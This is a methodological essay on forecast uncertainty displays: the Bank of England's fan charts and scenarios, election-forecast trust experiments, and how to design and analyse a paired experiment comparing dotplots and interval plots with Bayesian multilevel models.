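The Bank of England has been debating its fan charts since 2024, when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed its forecasting. Bernanke advised dropping the charts because they conveyed "little useful information" that the Bank couldn't communicate more directly. He also recommended putting less emphasis on the central forecast and developing alternative scenarios. The Bank accepted all the recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts*. Aikman and Barwell (2026) list the proposal to retire the fan chart among the main themes in their summary of reactions from academics, market economists and other Bank watchers.

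The Bank kept the chart at first. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Bank would keep fan charts "for now" for inflation, economic output and unemployment, but would base the bands only on past forecast errors. The committee that sets interest rates would use words instead of adjusting the fan if it thought inflation was more likely to be above the forecast than below it.

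That change makes the bands easier to interpret. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, object that the older fans mixed past errors with judgement. They also found that the Bank's inflation fans were fairly well calibrated and its output growth fans less so. Calibration matters to the insurance argument because the experiment's 90% band contained 90% of outcomes. If a 90% band in a real forecast contains only 70%, the forecaster will have to explain misses that should have been rare according to the chart.

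Dhami and colleagues say the main reason for changing the Bank's approach is that the economy is unstable. After the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and other shocks, they consider it risky to rely on one model or projection. A scenario can also show why inflation might turn out differently, for example because higher energy prices push up wages, whereas a band shows only by how much. In *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, from November 2025, Governor Andrew Bailey (2025) presented the new reports, which include detailed scenarios as well as the central projection.

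In April 2026 the Bank of England went further and, because of the war in Iran, published three scenarios and no central forecast (Reuters, 2026). Taylor, in *Central reservations*, calls this unusual and says the only other recent case was in May 2020, when one illustrative scenario replaced the central projection and its fan chart. The July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* again had a central projection, together with scenarios. In Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, former members of the rate-setting committee defended the use of scenarios.

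Scenarios may protect a forecaster much as a fan chart does. In the mildest of the April scenarios, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. In its *Monetary Policy Report* for November 2026, the Bank of England expects inflation to reach around 5% by the middle of 2027. If the Bank had published the mildest path as its only forecast, it would now look like a bad miss. But a scenario with no probability attached can hardly be wrong, so it also gives the public little basis for judging the forecaster. The Bank also examines its own forecasts in its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which provides another way to hold it to account.

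The experiment doesn't refute Bernanke, who wanted the Bank to communicate uncertainty differently, not to hide it. McMahon and colleagues compared fan charts with point forecasts, and this version of their paper leaves out scenarios. They accept that verbal descriptions might work too. They sensibly advise central banks to keep their fan charts until they have a suitable replacement, but the evidence for the chart's protective effect is weaker than their conclusion suggests.

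### Choosing an election forecaster again

Yang and colleagues followed people through more outcomes. In three experiments, 498 people with ties to US swing states each saw forecasts for ten simulated presidential elections. One candidate's chance of winning ranged from 5% to 94% across the ten, and two of the forecasts favoured the eventual loser. Accurate forecasts with these probabilities would favour the loser about 2.5 times in ten on average, so two misses were no good reason to lose trust.

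Each display appeared as a separate forecasting website. One gave a text summary, such as "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes", and the likely range of electoral votes. Another used a quantile dotplot with 100 dots. A third showed shaded intervals on a histogram, and the fourth showed an animation called Plinko, in which balls bounce through rows of pegs and pile up into a dotplot. After each election, participants rated how accurate, reliable and trustworthy the site was. They then chose a site for the next election, which the researchers treated as a behavioural measure of trust.

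| Experiment | People | Estimated choices at the last election |
|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | Text 44%, dotplot 37%, intervals 18% |
| Second | 119 | Dotplot 66%, Plinko 34% |
| Third | 79 | Text 56%, dotplot 44% |

People clearly preferred some sites to others, but they rated their trust in each about the same, at around 5 out of 7 on average. A designer who looked only at these trust ratings would have concluded that the format made little difference.

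In the first experiment, people were 14 percentage points more likely to choose the dotplot after a correct forecast than after an incorrect one (95% credible interval 3 to 24). They also rated the interval display 0.34 points higher (0.01 to 0.67), and effects for the other displays went in the same direction. People also tended to trust a forecast more if it favoured their own candidate, although this effect was less consistent.

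The team tried two ways of reducing the damage. The first was to widen the forecast to offset people's habit of treating a likely win as nearly certain. For dotplots, they roughly doubled the standard deviation, so an 85% chance of winning appeared as about 70%, and a note on the site explained the adjustment. Stated trust in the dotplot rose by 0.16 points (0.02 to 0.30), but the change had no clear effect on which site people chose.

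The second was to mark the actual result on the forecast after the election, so that people could see the forecast had allowed for it. This had little effect on average and sometimes lowered ratings, perhaps because it reminded people of the mistake.

The choices are not a pure measure of trust. All the sites used the same forecasts, so participants who left one after a miss changed the display, not the forecaster. When participants explained their choices, 22% mentioned accuracy, but 19% mentioned how easy the site was to understand, 15% simply preferred one and 11% said it was easier to read. The labels also differed. Those on the text and the dotplot gave each candidate's chance of winning, while the label on the intervals gave a range of electoral votes, which is less helpful to someone who wants to know who will win.

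The ranking of formats may also depend on the audience and the setting. In an unplanned analysis, supporters of the Democratic candidate chose the dotplot slightly more often than text in the first experiment, while other participants generally favored text. In an earlier study of the 2022 midterm elections, which Yang and colleagues describe, participants trusted intervals most, but trust in dotplots rose once the results were known.

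All the election sites showed uncertainty, so we can't tell from these experiments whether displaying it protects trust. As in the inflation experiment, people penalised good forecasts that missed through bad luck. The inflation forecasts were the best anyone could have made. In the election experiments, the researchers chose correct and incorrect forecasts of similar quality, so a forecast that picked the wrong winner was about as close to the electoral vote count as one that picked the right winner. People still penalised the misses with every format.

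Timing may explain why fan charts gave some protection while marking the election result did not. People with fan charts saw the possible errors before the miss, but the marks appeared only afterwards, when they could look like an excuse. This is only a guess, because the two projects differ in many other ways, but a forecaster can easily act on it by showing the likely size of an error with the forecast itself.

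## Setting up a paired comparison of two displays

Suppose a council wants to know whether its car park staff would make better salting decisions with a quantile dotplot of the overnight low than with the 95% interval plot they use now. It can test this by having the same people decide with both displays. The order of the steps matters, because each depends on the ones before it:

1. Write down the decision and the payoff for every combination of action and outcome.
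2. Calculate the value of information, and change the task if it is close to zero.
3. Choose the forecasts.
4. Decide who sees which display, with which forecasts, in which order.
5. Set the payment.
6. Choose the sample.
7. Register the plan before collecting data.

Researchers often skip the first step. *In Pursuit of Error*, by Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, surveyed 86 user studies of uncertainty displays and found that the studies tended to measure accuracy instead of decision quality.

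### Why the payoff comes first

Suppose two participants see a 10.6% chance of freezing. One decides to spread salt after imagining a customer breaking a hip, while the other decides against it with the salt budget in mind. If the researchers never stated a payoff, both may have chosen well for the problem they had in mind.

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, the 2025 version of their paper on decision theory, Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that researchers can't call such responses biased. For a response to count as biased, participants must know the payoffs, and an ideal decision-maker must be able to find the best action from what participants were told and shown. A full forecast of tonight's low gives the chance of freezing directly. If a display shows only a signal, such as a warning, participants also need to know how often it freezes (the prior).

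Suppose an ice alarm is right on 80% of freezing nights and 80% of other nights. When the alarm stays silent, the chance of freezing is 2% if 8% of nights freeze and 20% if half do. The best choice is to leave the car park unsalted in the first case and salt it in the second, so a participant who doesn't know how often it freezes can't work out what to do.

The paper also describes an imaginary study of election displays. Participants support an assigned candidate and say whether they would vote in each of ten simulated elections. Voting is free, and they earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins. An animation makes people's votes depend more on how close the race is, so the researchers conclude that it leads to better decisions. But participants' votes don't affect the simulated results, so they earn the same whether or not they vote. Charging 25 cents to vote and explaining the simulation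 would give the task a correct answer, which is never to vote. The task still wouldn't be useful, because the share of people voting would only measure how many misunderstood the simulation.

Real readers seldom have a stated payoff, but Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that leaving the payoff vague in an experiment won't make people act as they do in real life, because they don't bring their real goals with them. Someone may vote in a real election to feel like a good citizen, but has little reason to feel that way about voting in a simulated one. Some of the variation in responses to a vague task comes from people guessing what the researchers want. The argument doesn't rule out randomised studies without a payoff, which can still show that a display changed what people did, but not that they decided badly.

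This answers the objection only in part, because a result under one payoff may not hold under another. The council could ask staff how they weigh needless salting against an unsalted icy morning, much as the bus team asked riders about being late, and then test two plausible payoffs. If the dotplot does better under both, the result is useful even to staff who weigh the two mistakes differently.

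### Choosing the forecasts

With the payoffs from the original car park example, salting is worthwhile above a 9.1% chance of freezing, and the forecast is worth up to 2.27 points a night. A wrong decision loses 1.6 points when the chance is 10.6%, but 7.5 points when it is 15.9%. The experiment needs forecasts both near the threshold and far from it. Those near it help detect small reading errors, but these barely affect the score. Errors on forecasts far from the threshold affect the score more, but fewer people make them.

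The choice of forecasts can also determine which display performs better. With 20 dots, the four forecasts in the example put zero, one, two and three dots below freezing. Someone who salts when at least two dots are below freezing will make the right decision for all four. But a forecast with an 8% chance of freezing also puts two dots below freezing, so someone following the same rule would waste salt. A test that happened to leave out forecasts between 7.5% and 9.1% would make the dotplot look better than it is. Sampling forecasts from past winters, without looking at how they appear in each display, helps to avoid this.

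Each person also needs different forecasts for the two displays, or they may remember their earlier answers. In the pilot for *Visualizing Dimensionality Reduction Artifacts* (2017), which compared two ways of displaying complex data, participants recognised the datasets if they had seen the more detailed display first. The researchers therefore always showed the simpler display first, which stopped the recognition but gave any benefit of practice to the more detailed display.

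A better solution is to use matched forecasts. Multiplying every temperature in Celsius by 0.8 turns a forecast with a mean of 5°C and a standard deviation of 4°C into one with a mean of 4°C and a standard deviation of 3.2°C. The chart looks different, but the chance of freezing is still 10.6%. If the original forecasts are set A and the rescaled ones are set B, 64 people can be divided at random into four groups of 16:

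| Group | First 20 nights | Last 20 nights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interval plot, set A | Dotplot, set B |
| 2 | Interval plot, set B | Dotplot, set A |
| 3 | Dotplot, set A | Interval plot, set B |
| 4 | Dotplot, set B | Interval plot, set A |

Each display comes first equally often, which is called *counterbalancing*, and appears equally often with each set. *Multimodal Data Comprehension* (2026), an experiment on whether people should see a chart or its text first, used similar precautions. Each online participant saw two examples in each order and never saw the same example or type of chart twice. The researchers gave each person only four trials to limit fatigue.

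### Why pairing helps

Some people are better at this kind of task than others, whichever display they use. In a between-subject design, one group may do better simply because it includes more of these people. A paired design removes this source of error.

Let σ be the standard deviation of people's average scores with one display, and ρ the correlation between their scores with the two displays. The difference between one person's two scores has a variance of σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 − ρ). If *n* people use both displays, the standard error of the average difference is

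σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the same *n* people are split into two equal groups, each group's average has a variance of 2σ²/*n*. The two variances add, so the standard error is

σ√(4/*n*)

Suppose 64 people take part, σ is 12 points and ρ is 0.5. The standard error is 12 × √(1/64), or 1.5 points, with the paired design and 12 × √(4/64), or 3.0 points, with two groups of 32. To reach 1.5 points, the two-group design would need 256 people. Each would use one display instead of two, so total participant time would double.

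| Correlation between a person's two scores | Standard error, 64 people paired | People needed for the same precision in two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 128 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 256 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 640 |

Pairing helps even if a person's two scores are uncorrelated, because each person provides a score for both displays. The comparison is slightly unfair to the two-group design, because people who see only one display could use the time saved to do more trials with it. If half the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between people and half from noise in individual trials, doubling the trials reduces the two-group standard error from 3.0 to 2.6, which is still well above that of the paired design.

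Gains of this size can occur in real data. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) re-analysed a survey in which 453 people rated government spending on both "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". The standard error was 0.033 points on a three-point scale when they used both answers from each person, and 0.070 when they used only the first. By the formulas above, this implies a correlation of a little under 0.6.

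### What people carry from one display to the next

*The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) identifies three extra assumptions behind paired designs. Everyone must complete both halves, the passage of time must not change the outcome, and the first condition's effect must not last into the second. Counterbalancing deals with ordinary practice and fatigue, because each display comes second equally often. The third assumption is usually the hardest to defend. In the fantasy-sports experiment, for example, many people who had relied on marked means kept looking for them after the marks disappeared.

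Suppose the dotplot raises scores by 6 points compared with the interval plot. People who start with dots learn to think about how much of the forecast lies below zero, which later raises their scores with intervals by 4 points. People who start with intervals learn nothing that helps them with dots. The dotplot then leads by 6 points in the first half but only 2 in the second, for an average of 4, which is 2 points too low. If starting with intervals also raised later dotplot scores by 4 points, the dotplot would lead by 6 in both halves and there would be no bias. Liu and Zhang show that the bias is half the difference between the average carry-over in the two orders.

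The analysis can include order with this model:

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × dots + *b*₂ × late + *b*₃ × dots × late

Here "dots" is 1 for the dotplot and 0 for the interval plot, and "late" is 1 for the second half and 0 for the first. The dotplot's advantage is *b*₁ in the first half and *b*₁ + *b*₃ in the second, so the average advantage is *b*₁ + *b*₃/2. In the example, *b*₁ is 6 and *b*₃ is −4, which gives 4. The standard errors must account for both scores coming from the same person. If both orders have the same number of people, a model without the order terms gives the same average. Liu and Zhang recommend including the order terms because dropouts can leave more people in one order than the other.

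A nonsignificant test of whether *b*₃ differs from zero is weak evidence that carry-over was equal. With 64 people and the figures above, the standard error of *b*₃ is 5.2 points, so the test would usually miss a gap of 4 points. When Liu and Zhang added an artificial carry-over effect to the survey data, the test failed to detect it. They also show that using this test to choose the analysis typically produces confidence intervals that contain the true effect less often than they should.

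They recommend explaining why carry-over should be about equal and reporting how large a gap would change the conclusion. If the dotplot's estimated advantage is 4 points with a standard error of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 7. A carry-over gap of 2 points in the dotplot's favour would move the lower end to about zero. Readers can then judge whether such a gap is plausible.

People who see both displays may also guess which one the researchers hope will do better, and try harder with it. Researchers can make their preference harder to guess by giving the displays neutral names and equally long tutorials, and can ask participants at the end to find out how many guessed.

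Researchers have tested how much these problems matter in survey experiments. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found little or no bias from measuring people more than once across six studies. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* retested this with 13,163 people in six classic experiments. Repeated measurement consistently made the estimated effects smaller, though not by much on average. Those experiments mostly concerned political opinions, which people may want to keep consistent. A method of reading charts could carry over more strongly from one display to the next.

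### When to use separate groups

A between-subject design is better for studying first impressions, or when the first display teaches people something they can't set aside. Someone who has just used a dotplot is a poor test of whether a newcomer would mistake the ends of an interval for the day's high and low. List also notes that people in paired designs usually behave more rationally because they have something to compare. The council's staff would normally see only one display, so a paired experiment might overestimate how well they would decide in practice.

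Practical reasons can also favor using separate groups. *Reclaiming the Horizon* (2023), a study of charts for data with very large ranges, used them to avoid learning effects and reduce the number of trials per person, but acknowledged that random assignment might leave one group with more experts. *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (2017) adds that online recruitment makes large samples easy to get and that online participants prefer short sessions.

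The choice between a paired and a between-subject design can affect the results. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, describe comparisons in economics and psychology in which the two designs sometimes agreed and sometimes didn't. A council that is unsure can run the paired version and also report the results from the first half alone, which is a valid but less precise between-subject experiment.

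### Paying for good decisions

A payment scheme should make it worthwhile to study the displays. Wu and colleagues checked this for the bus experiment by comparing an ideal participant's total pay, including the guaranteed $1.25, without and with the forecast:

| | Brunch | Festival | Museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pay for the best fixed arrival time | $1.98 | $3.78 | $2.44 |
| Total pay for perfect use of the forecast | $2.05 | $4.05 | $2.48 |
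| Increase | 3% | 7% | 2% |

In the fantasy-sports experiment, the increase was 31%. Wu and colleagues suggest subtracting an amount that almost everyone would earn anyway, such as the coins from staying at home for the full 30 minutes. In the brunch scenario, that is only 240 of about 1,080 coins per trial. After that subtraction, perfect use of the forecast would raise pay by only 11%, even without the guaranteed $1.25. Subtracting 1,000 coins would make perfect use pay more than twice as much as ignoring the forecast, but many participants would end up with zero coins and have the same reason to gamble as players of the road-salting game.

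The council could avoid most of this by basing payment on the expected result of each decision instead of the simulated weather. Suppose participants start with 400 points, lose the expected cost of each of their 40 decisions, and receive a $3 fee plus 5 cents for every point left. With the four equally common forecasts from the car park example, someone who salts every night gets $4.60, someone who never salts gets about $7.10, and someone who decides perfectly gets about $11.60, which is 64% more than never salting.

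Paying participants for expected results keeps luck with the weather from outweighing the reward for good decisions. It also pays them by the same rule the researchers use to judge them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline found that only 7 of the 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions they assessed had clearly done this. If the rules differ, participants may make the choices that pay best and still look biased in the analysis.

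A prize for the top score can encourage risky answers, because a participant who has fallen behind may have a better chance of winning with them, even if careful answers would earn more points on average. In *Evaluating Bayesian Model Visualisations* (Stein and Williamson, 2022), each of the 22 participants received a £10 voucher, and the one with the highest total got another £50.

### How many people to recruit

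The sample size depends on the smallest difference that would change the council's choice. A difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With 64 people, that is 4.2 points. To detect 3 points, the council would need about 126 people. The council can estimate σ and ρ from a pilot, which will also show whether the task is too easy or too hard. Stein and Williamson checked that answers were better than random but fell short of the optimum, and found that three of their 24 tasks were probably too easy.

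A paired study can be useful even with few participants. In *DataRecycle*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of showing conflicting figures from the web, a density plot and a bar whose outline is a complementary cumulative curve. Twelve people used both displays, six in each order, for five kinds of reading task. They were significantly more accurate with the cumulative bars on four of the five, with p < 0.001 on three of those, including estimating the chance that a value exceeds a threshold.

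With 12 people, a p-value that low means the average improvement was at least 1.28 times the standard deviation of the individual improvements. If those were normally distributed, about nine people in ten would do better with the bars. Twelve people are therefore enough to detect a large benefit that most people share. The threshold result agrees with the older experiments in which cumulative plots worked best for reading probabilities.

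But the study can't rule out moderate differences on the remaining task, finding the most and least consistent values. If σ were 12 and ρ were 0.5, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and a difference would have to reach 7.6 points to be significant. The standard error of the carry-over gap would be 12 points, so six people in each order would provide almost no information about it. Carry-over matters here because both displays used the same charts in the same sequence, and participants may have remembered some answers.

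The researchers also ran ten tests, five for accuracy and five for speed, without correcting for multiple comparisons. The accuracy result for finding extreme values, reported only as p < 0.05, would probably not remain significant after a correction, but the three strongest accuracy results would. None of the tasks involved a decision with a payoff, so the study can't show whether people would make better decisions with the bars.

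### What to register

The council should register its main outcome, sample size, payment rule and analysis, including the order terms, and decide in advance whom to exclude. Comprehension checks are useful because a poor score could otherwise mean that someone misunderstood the task rather than the display. The same checks must apply whichever display came first. The main paired analysis should exclude all data from anyone who fails a check or drops out halfway, and the council should report how many people this removed from each order.

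The plan should also state what would count as evidence of no important difference. Stein and Williamson concluded that animation had no effect because the middle half of the differences in decision-question scores ran from −0.38 to 0.84 points out of 10, which includes zero. But that range shows how much the differences varied between comparisons, not how precisely the study estimated their average, so animation could still have had a small average benefit. The council could instead register that it will keep the interval plot unless the 95% interval for the dotplot's average advantage lies entirely above, say, 1 point.

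Before registering, the council can test the plan on simulated participants, such as one who decides perfectly, one who salts whenever the interval crosses zero and one who never salts. If the planned analysis can't tell them apart, the council can still change the forecasts or add more nights.

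## Estimating the effect with a posterior model

Suppose 64 people took part in the council's experiment and scored 3 points higher on average with the quantile dotplot than with the interval plot. The standard error is 1.5 points because everyone used both displays. With two separate groups of 32, it would have been 3 points. The council has to estimate how much of the difference is due to the display rather than chance, and decide whether that effect is large enough to justify a new display.

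### Combining the result with a prior

Before the experiment, the council might have expected a small difference that could favour either display. A normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 points expresses this, because it gives a 95% chance that the true gain lies between −3.9 and 3.9 points.

If the prior and the error in the data are both normal, the posterior is normal too. Its mean is an average of the prior mean and the observed gain, weighted by their *precisions*. A precision is one divided by the square of the standard deviation or standard error. For the paired design, the calculation is:

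- precision of the prior: 1/2² = 0.25
- precision of the data: 1/1.5² = 0.444
- posterior mean: (0.25 × 0 + 0.444 × 3)/(0.25 + 0.444) = 1.92
- posterior standard deviation: √(1/(0.25 + 0.444)) = 1.2

The posterior mean is 1.6 standard deviations above zero, so the dotplot has a 95% chance of being better on average. In the two-group design, the data's precision is only 0.111, so the same observed gain of 3 points gives a posterior mean of 0.92 and a 71% chance that the dotplot is better.

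| Design | Standard deviation of prior | Posterior mean ± standard deviation | Chance of any gain | Chance of a gain above 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 2 | 0.92 ± 1.66 | 71% | 26% |
| Paired | 2 | 1.92 ± 1.20 | 95% | 47% |
| Paired | 1 | 0.92 ± 0.83 | 87% | 10% |
| Paired | 4 | 2.63 ± 1.40 | 97% | 67% |
| Paired | No limit (flat prior) | 3.00 ± 1.50 | 98% | 75% |

Suppose that retraining the staff is worthwhile only if the dotplot gains at least 2 points. The paired result gives a 47% chance of that, even though the dotplot is very probably better. The expected gain of 1.92 is just short of 2, so a council that had to decide today would keep the interval plot, but it might do better to test more people. If another 64 people also gained 3 points on average, the chance of a gain above 2 would rise to 64%.

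The last three rows show how much the answer depends on the prior. Almost all of these priors support the claim that the dotplot is better, but the chance of a gain above 2 points ranges from 10% to 75%. The council should therefore choose the prior before seeing the data, preferably from the results of earlier experiments, and report the results under other priors too. A flat prior is also a choice, since it treats a gain of 1,000 points as just as plausible as a gain of 1.

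### From average scores to single decisions

The hand calculation reduces each person to one number. A *multilevel model* uses the individual decisions, so it can also estimate how people respond to risk, how they improve with practice and how much they differ.

The council's staff either salt or don't, so the model predicts *p*, the probability of salting. Logistic regression does this through the log odds of *p*, written logit(*p*), which can take any value while *p* stays between 0 and 1. The simplest version has one term for the display:

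logit(*p*) = *a* + *b* × dots

With "dots" coded as before (1 for the dotplot, 0 for the interval plot), this compares only how often people salt. Someone who salts on all the wrong nights can salt as often as someone who decides perfectly, so the model also needs a measure of each night's risk. Kale and colleagues used the log odds of the relevant probability minus the log odds at the threshold for acting. This *evidence* is zero when salting and not salting are equally good. With the car park's threshold of 1/11, it is −2.77, −0.69, 0.17 and 0.63 on the four kinds of night.

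With practice, order and differences between people added, the full model for person *i* is:

logit(*p*) = (*a* + *u*ᵢ) + (*b* + *v*ᵢ) × dots + (*c* + *d* × dots) × evidence + *e* × trial + *f* × late + *g* × dots × late

- *a* is a typical person's readiness to salt at the threshold with the interval plot, and *u*ᵢ is how far person *i* differs from that.
- *b* is the change in readiness with the dotplot, and *v*ᵢ is how far person *i*'s change differs from the typical one.
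- *c* is how strongly decisions respond to risk with the interval plot, and *d* is how much more strongly they respond with the dotplot.
- *e* is the effect of practice. "Trial" counts the nights within each half of the experiment, with the middle night as zero.
- *f* and *g* handle the order of the displays. If "late" is −½ in the first half and ½ in the second, *b* is the average over both halves.

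The model treats the *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ as draws from normal distributions and estimates their spread, so each person's estimate also uses everyone else's data. The arithmetic resembles the hand calculation. Suppose the dotplot's effect on scores averages 3 points and varies between people with a standard deviation of 9, and an estimate of one person's effect from 20 nights per display has a standard error of 8. For someone who scored 15 points higher with dots, the best estimate of the effect is 9.7 points, because part of the 15 was probably luck.

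Leaving out *v*ᵢ is a serious mistake in a paired design because the model then treats 20 nights from one person as nearly as informative about the average effect as 20 nights from different people. With the numbers above, the standard error would be about 1.0 instead of 1.5, and the chance of a gain above 2 points would appear to be 67% instead of 47%. The model in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* gives each participant a separate level but assumes that everyone responds to a low-confidence caption in the same way. Its credible intervals are probably too narrow if people responded differently.

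### Matching the model to the response

If the staff estimated the chance of freezing instead of deciding, the analyst could use a *linear in log odds* model, in which the log odds of the estimate are a straight-line function of the log odds of the true probability. A rise from 50% to 60% then counts as much as one from 95% to 96.6%, which fits a theory that the brain represents probabilities on this scale. In the fantasy-sports experiment, Kale and colleagues also modelled the scatter of the estimates, because pilot data showed that it changed with the true probability, the display and practice. They excluded 17 people who gave only one or two different answers, because they had trouble fitting the model to them. The exclusion wasn't in their registered plan, and it may have removed some of the people who understood the charts least.

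Scores expressed as a share of the best possible payoff need another model, because they can't exceed 100% and tend to bunch just below it. A normal distribution with a mean of 97% and a standard deviation of 3 points would put 16% of scores above 100%. *Beta regression* avoids this by using a distribution confined to values between 0 and 1, with mean μ, precision φ and variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ).

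In their bus experiment, Fernandes and colleagues let both the mean and the precision depend on the display, the trial and the combination of the two. The model therefore allowed for people becoming more consistent as well as better on average, and for faster learning with some displays than others. It included an individual level and rate of learning for each person, but no individual display effect, because each person saw only one display. On the last trial, the estimates correspond to a precision of about 31 for the 50-dot plot and about 14 for the point-estimate display.

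Beta regression can't handle a score of exactly 1, so Fernandes and colleagues added one coin to the optimal payoff whenever someone chose perfectly. This turned a perfect score in the brunch scenario into 99.9%, which is harmless, but the size of the change depends on the units. If they had recorded payoffs in hundreds of coins, adding 1 would have turned a perfect score into 92%, lower than many imperfect decisions scored.

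Beta regression also fails if the council measures scores from the rational baseline, as Wu and colleagues recommend, because anyone who does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. It is then easier to model the actions and calculate the payoffs afterwards.

### Thresholds, sensitivity and payoffs

The coefficients of a logistic model are hard to interpret directly, but analysts can convert them into more useful measures. For a given display, the model reduces to logit(*p*) = intercept + slope × evidence, where *p* is the probability that a person chooses to salt. The point of subjective equality is the level of evidence at which *p* is 50%. The log odds are zero there, so the evidence equals −intercept/slope.

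The just-noticeable difference comes from the same line. The line reaches the log odds of 75%, logit(0.75) = 1.10, when the evidence is (1.10 − intercept)/slope. Subtracting the point of subjective equality from this gives a just-noticeable difference of 1.10/slope.

Suppose the model estimates *a* = −0.8, *b* = 0.5, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1. For a typical person halfway through the experiment, this gives:

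| | Interval plot | Quantile dotplot |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Slope | 2 | 3 |
| Point of subjective equality | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Just-noticeable difference | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Risk of freezing at which the person salts half the time | 13.0% | 10.0% |
| Risk at which the person salts three quarters of the time | 20.5% | 13.7% |
| Share of the value of information lost | 48% | 26% |

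The correct threshold is 9.1%, so this person is too reluctant to salt with either display, but less so with dots. The last row combines how often the person makes each mistake, based on the model's salting rates on the four kinds of night, with the cost of each mistake from the payoff table. Most of the improvement comes from the riskiest nights, when the person salts 83% of the time with dots and 62% with intervals.

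Software usually fits these models by producing thousands of *draws*, each a complete set of plausible coefficients. The analyst calculates the threshold or payoff for each draw, and the results together approximate the posterior distribution of that quantity. In their re-analysis of the sports experiment, Wu and colleagues used Kale and colleagues' model to simulate the decisions of 160 people per display, repeated this 100 times and scored the decisions. They warn that a model fitted too closely to one group of participants will give misleading payoffs for the next group.

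The point of subjective equality becomes unstable when the slope is close to zero. Someone who ignores the risk might have an intercept of −0.8 and a slope of 0.1, which puts the point at 8, or a 99.7% chance of freezing. That isn't a real threshold, and a few such values can distort an average. Plotting predicted salting rates against risk shows the same behaviour without dividing by the slope.

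### Checking the priors and the fit

A prior that looks reasonable for one coefficient can imply impossible or absurd responses when combined with others. Analysts look for such responses with a *prior predictive check*, which simulates data from the priors alone. Kale and colleagues ran this check while adding terms to their model one at a time. They centred each prior on unbiased responses and narrowed it enough to avoid impossible ones.

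*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* uses normal priors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, which it calls uninformative. On the log-odds scale, an effect of 2.5 raises a rate of 50% to 92%. If five such terms apply to the same trial, their sum has a standard deviation of 5.6, and about 60% of the rates predicted before fitting the model to data are nearly unanimous (below 5% or above 95%). The priors probably made little difference in the first experiment, which had more than 10,000 decisions, but they could matter in a study of 12 people.

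After fitting the model, the analyst can run a *posterior predictive check* by simulating new data from it and comparing them with the real data. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) warns that the usual bar graph is almost always useless for yes-or-no responses. If staff salted on 40% of nights, a model that predicts 40% for every person and every night will match the bars, even though it includes neither risk nor display as a predictor.

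A *calibration plot* shows more than the bar graph. It groups decisions by predicted probability and shows how often people actually salted in each group. If they salted on 60% of the nights for which the model predicted 80%, the model is wrong in a way the bar graph would not show. The choice of groups can change how the plot looks, so Säilynoja and colleagues recommend letting an algorithm set them, on the assumption that the observed rate never falls as the predicted rate rises. They also recommend plotting the errors against individual predictors. For the council, this could show whether the model fits one display or one kind of night badly.

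Payoff shares need a different check because smooth density plots can hide a spike at exactly 100%. Säilynoja and colleagues suggest looking for such spikes whenever a single value makes up more than 2% of the data. They often prefer quantile dotplots for this, since the dots show spikes and sharp limits that a smooth curve blurs.

Checking a model against the data used to fit it overstates how well it predicts. *Leave-one-out cross-validation* estimates how well the model would predict each observation if it were fitted to all the others. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* uses this method to compare two models of its second and third experiments. The model without a three-way interaction between risk, confidence and format predicted better, so the paper reports that one. The interaction didn't improve predictions, but it may still not be zero. Leaving out single decisions tests predictions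 about people already in the study, so an analyst who wants to test predictions about new people has to leave out all of a person's decisions together.

### The average gain and the people behind it

The posterior for an average can be narrow even when individual decisions vary widely. By the last trial with the 50-dot plot, the credible interval for the average bus rider's score ran from 95% to 98% of optimal. But Fernandes and colleagues' model predicted that about half of individual decisions would score below 95%, and about a fifth below 90%. Recruiting more riders would narrow the credible interval but not the spread of their decisions.

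The council could make the same mistake with its own result. There is a 95% chance that the dotplot is better on average, but if its effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 9 points, only about 58% of people would do better with it. In that case, the council might let staff choose their display, or find out who does worse with the dotplot before switching everyone.

In a logistic model, a typical person's probability of acting can differ from the group's average probability. Suppose that on a certain night half the staff have log odds of 0, so they salt 50% of the time, and the rest have log odds of 4, so they salt 98% of the time. The group salts 74% of the time, but someone with the average log odds of 2 would salt 88% of the time. A council planning its salt budget needs the group's figure. Fernandes and colleagues show predictions for both a typical rider and a random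 one.

### Comparisons that mislead

Combining scenarios can hide real effects. In the first power-grid experiment, a low-confidence caption made people more likely to turn the power off at a 25% risk but less likely at 50% and 75%. The three effects average −0.08 in log odds, which would suggest the caption hardly mattered. Fernandes and colleagues' model combines the scenarios, so it can't show whether the best display depends on the payoffs. Adding an interaction between display and scenario would fix this, though each estimate would be less precise.

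Reporting only the last trial describes how experienced users perform. That suits a bus app that people open every day, but not an evacuation map they may see once. The estimate for the last trial is also less certain, because if the trials are evenly spaced, the standard error of a fitted straight line is about twice as large at either end as in the middle. In the bus pilots, learning began to level off after about 30 trials, so a line that keeps rising on the log-odds scale until trial 40 may overstate the final score. Also reporting results for the first trial and for all trials together would let readers use the estimate that fits their situation.

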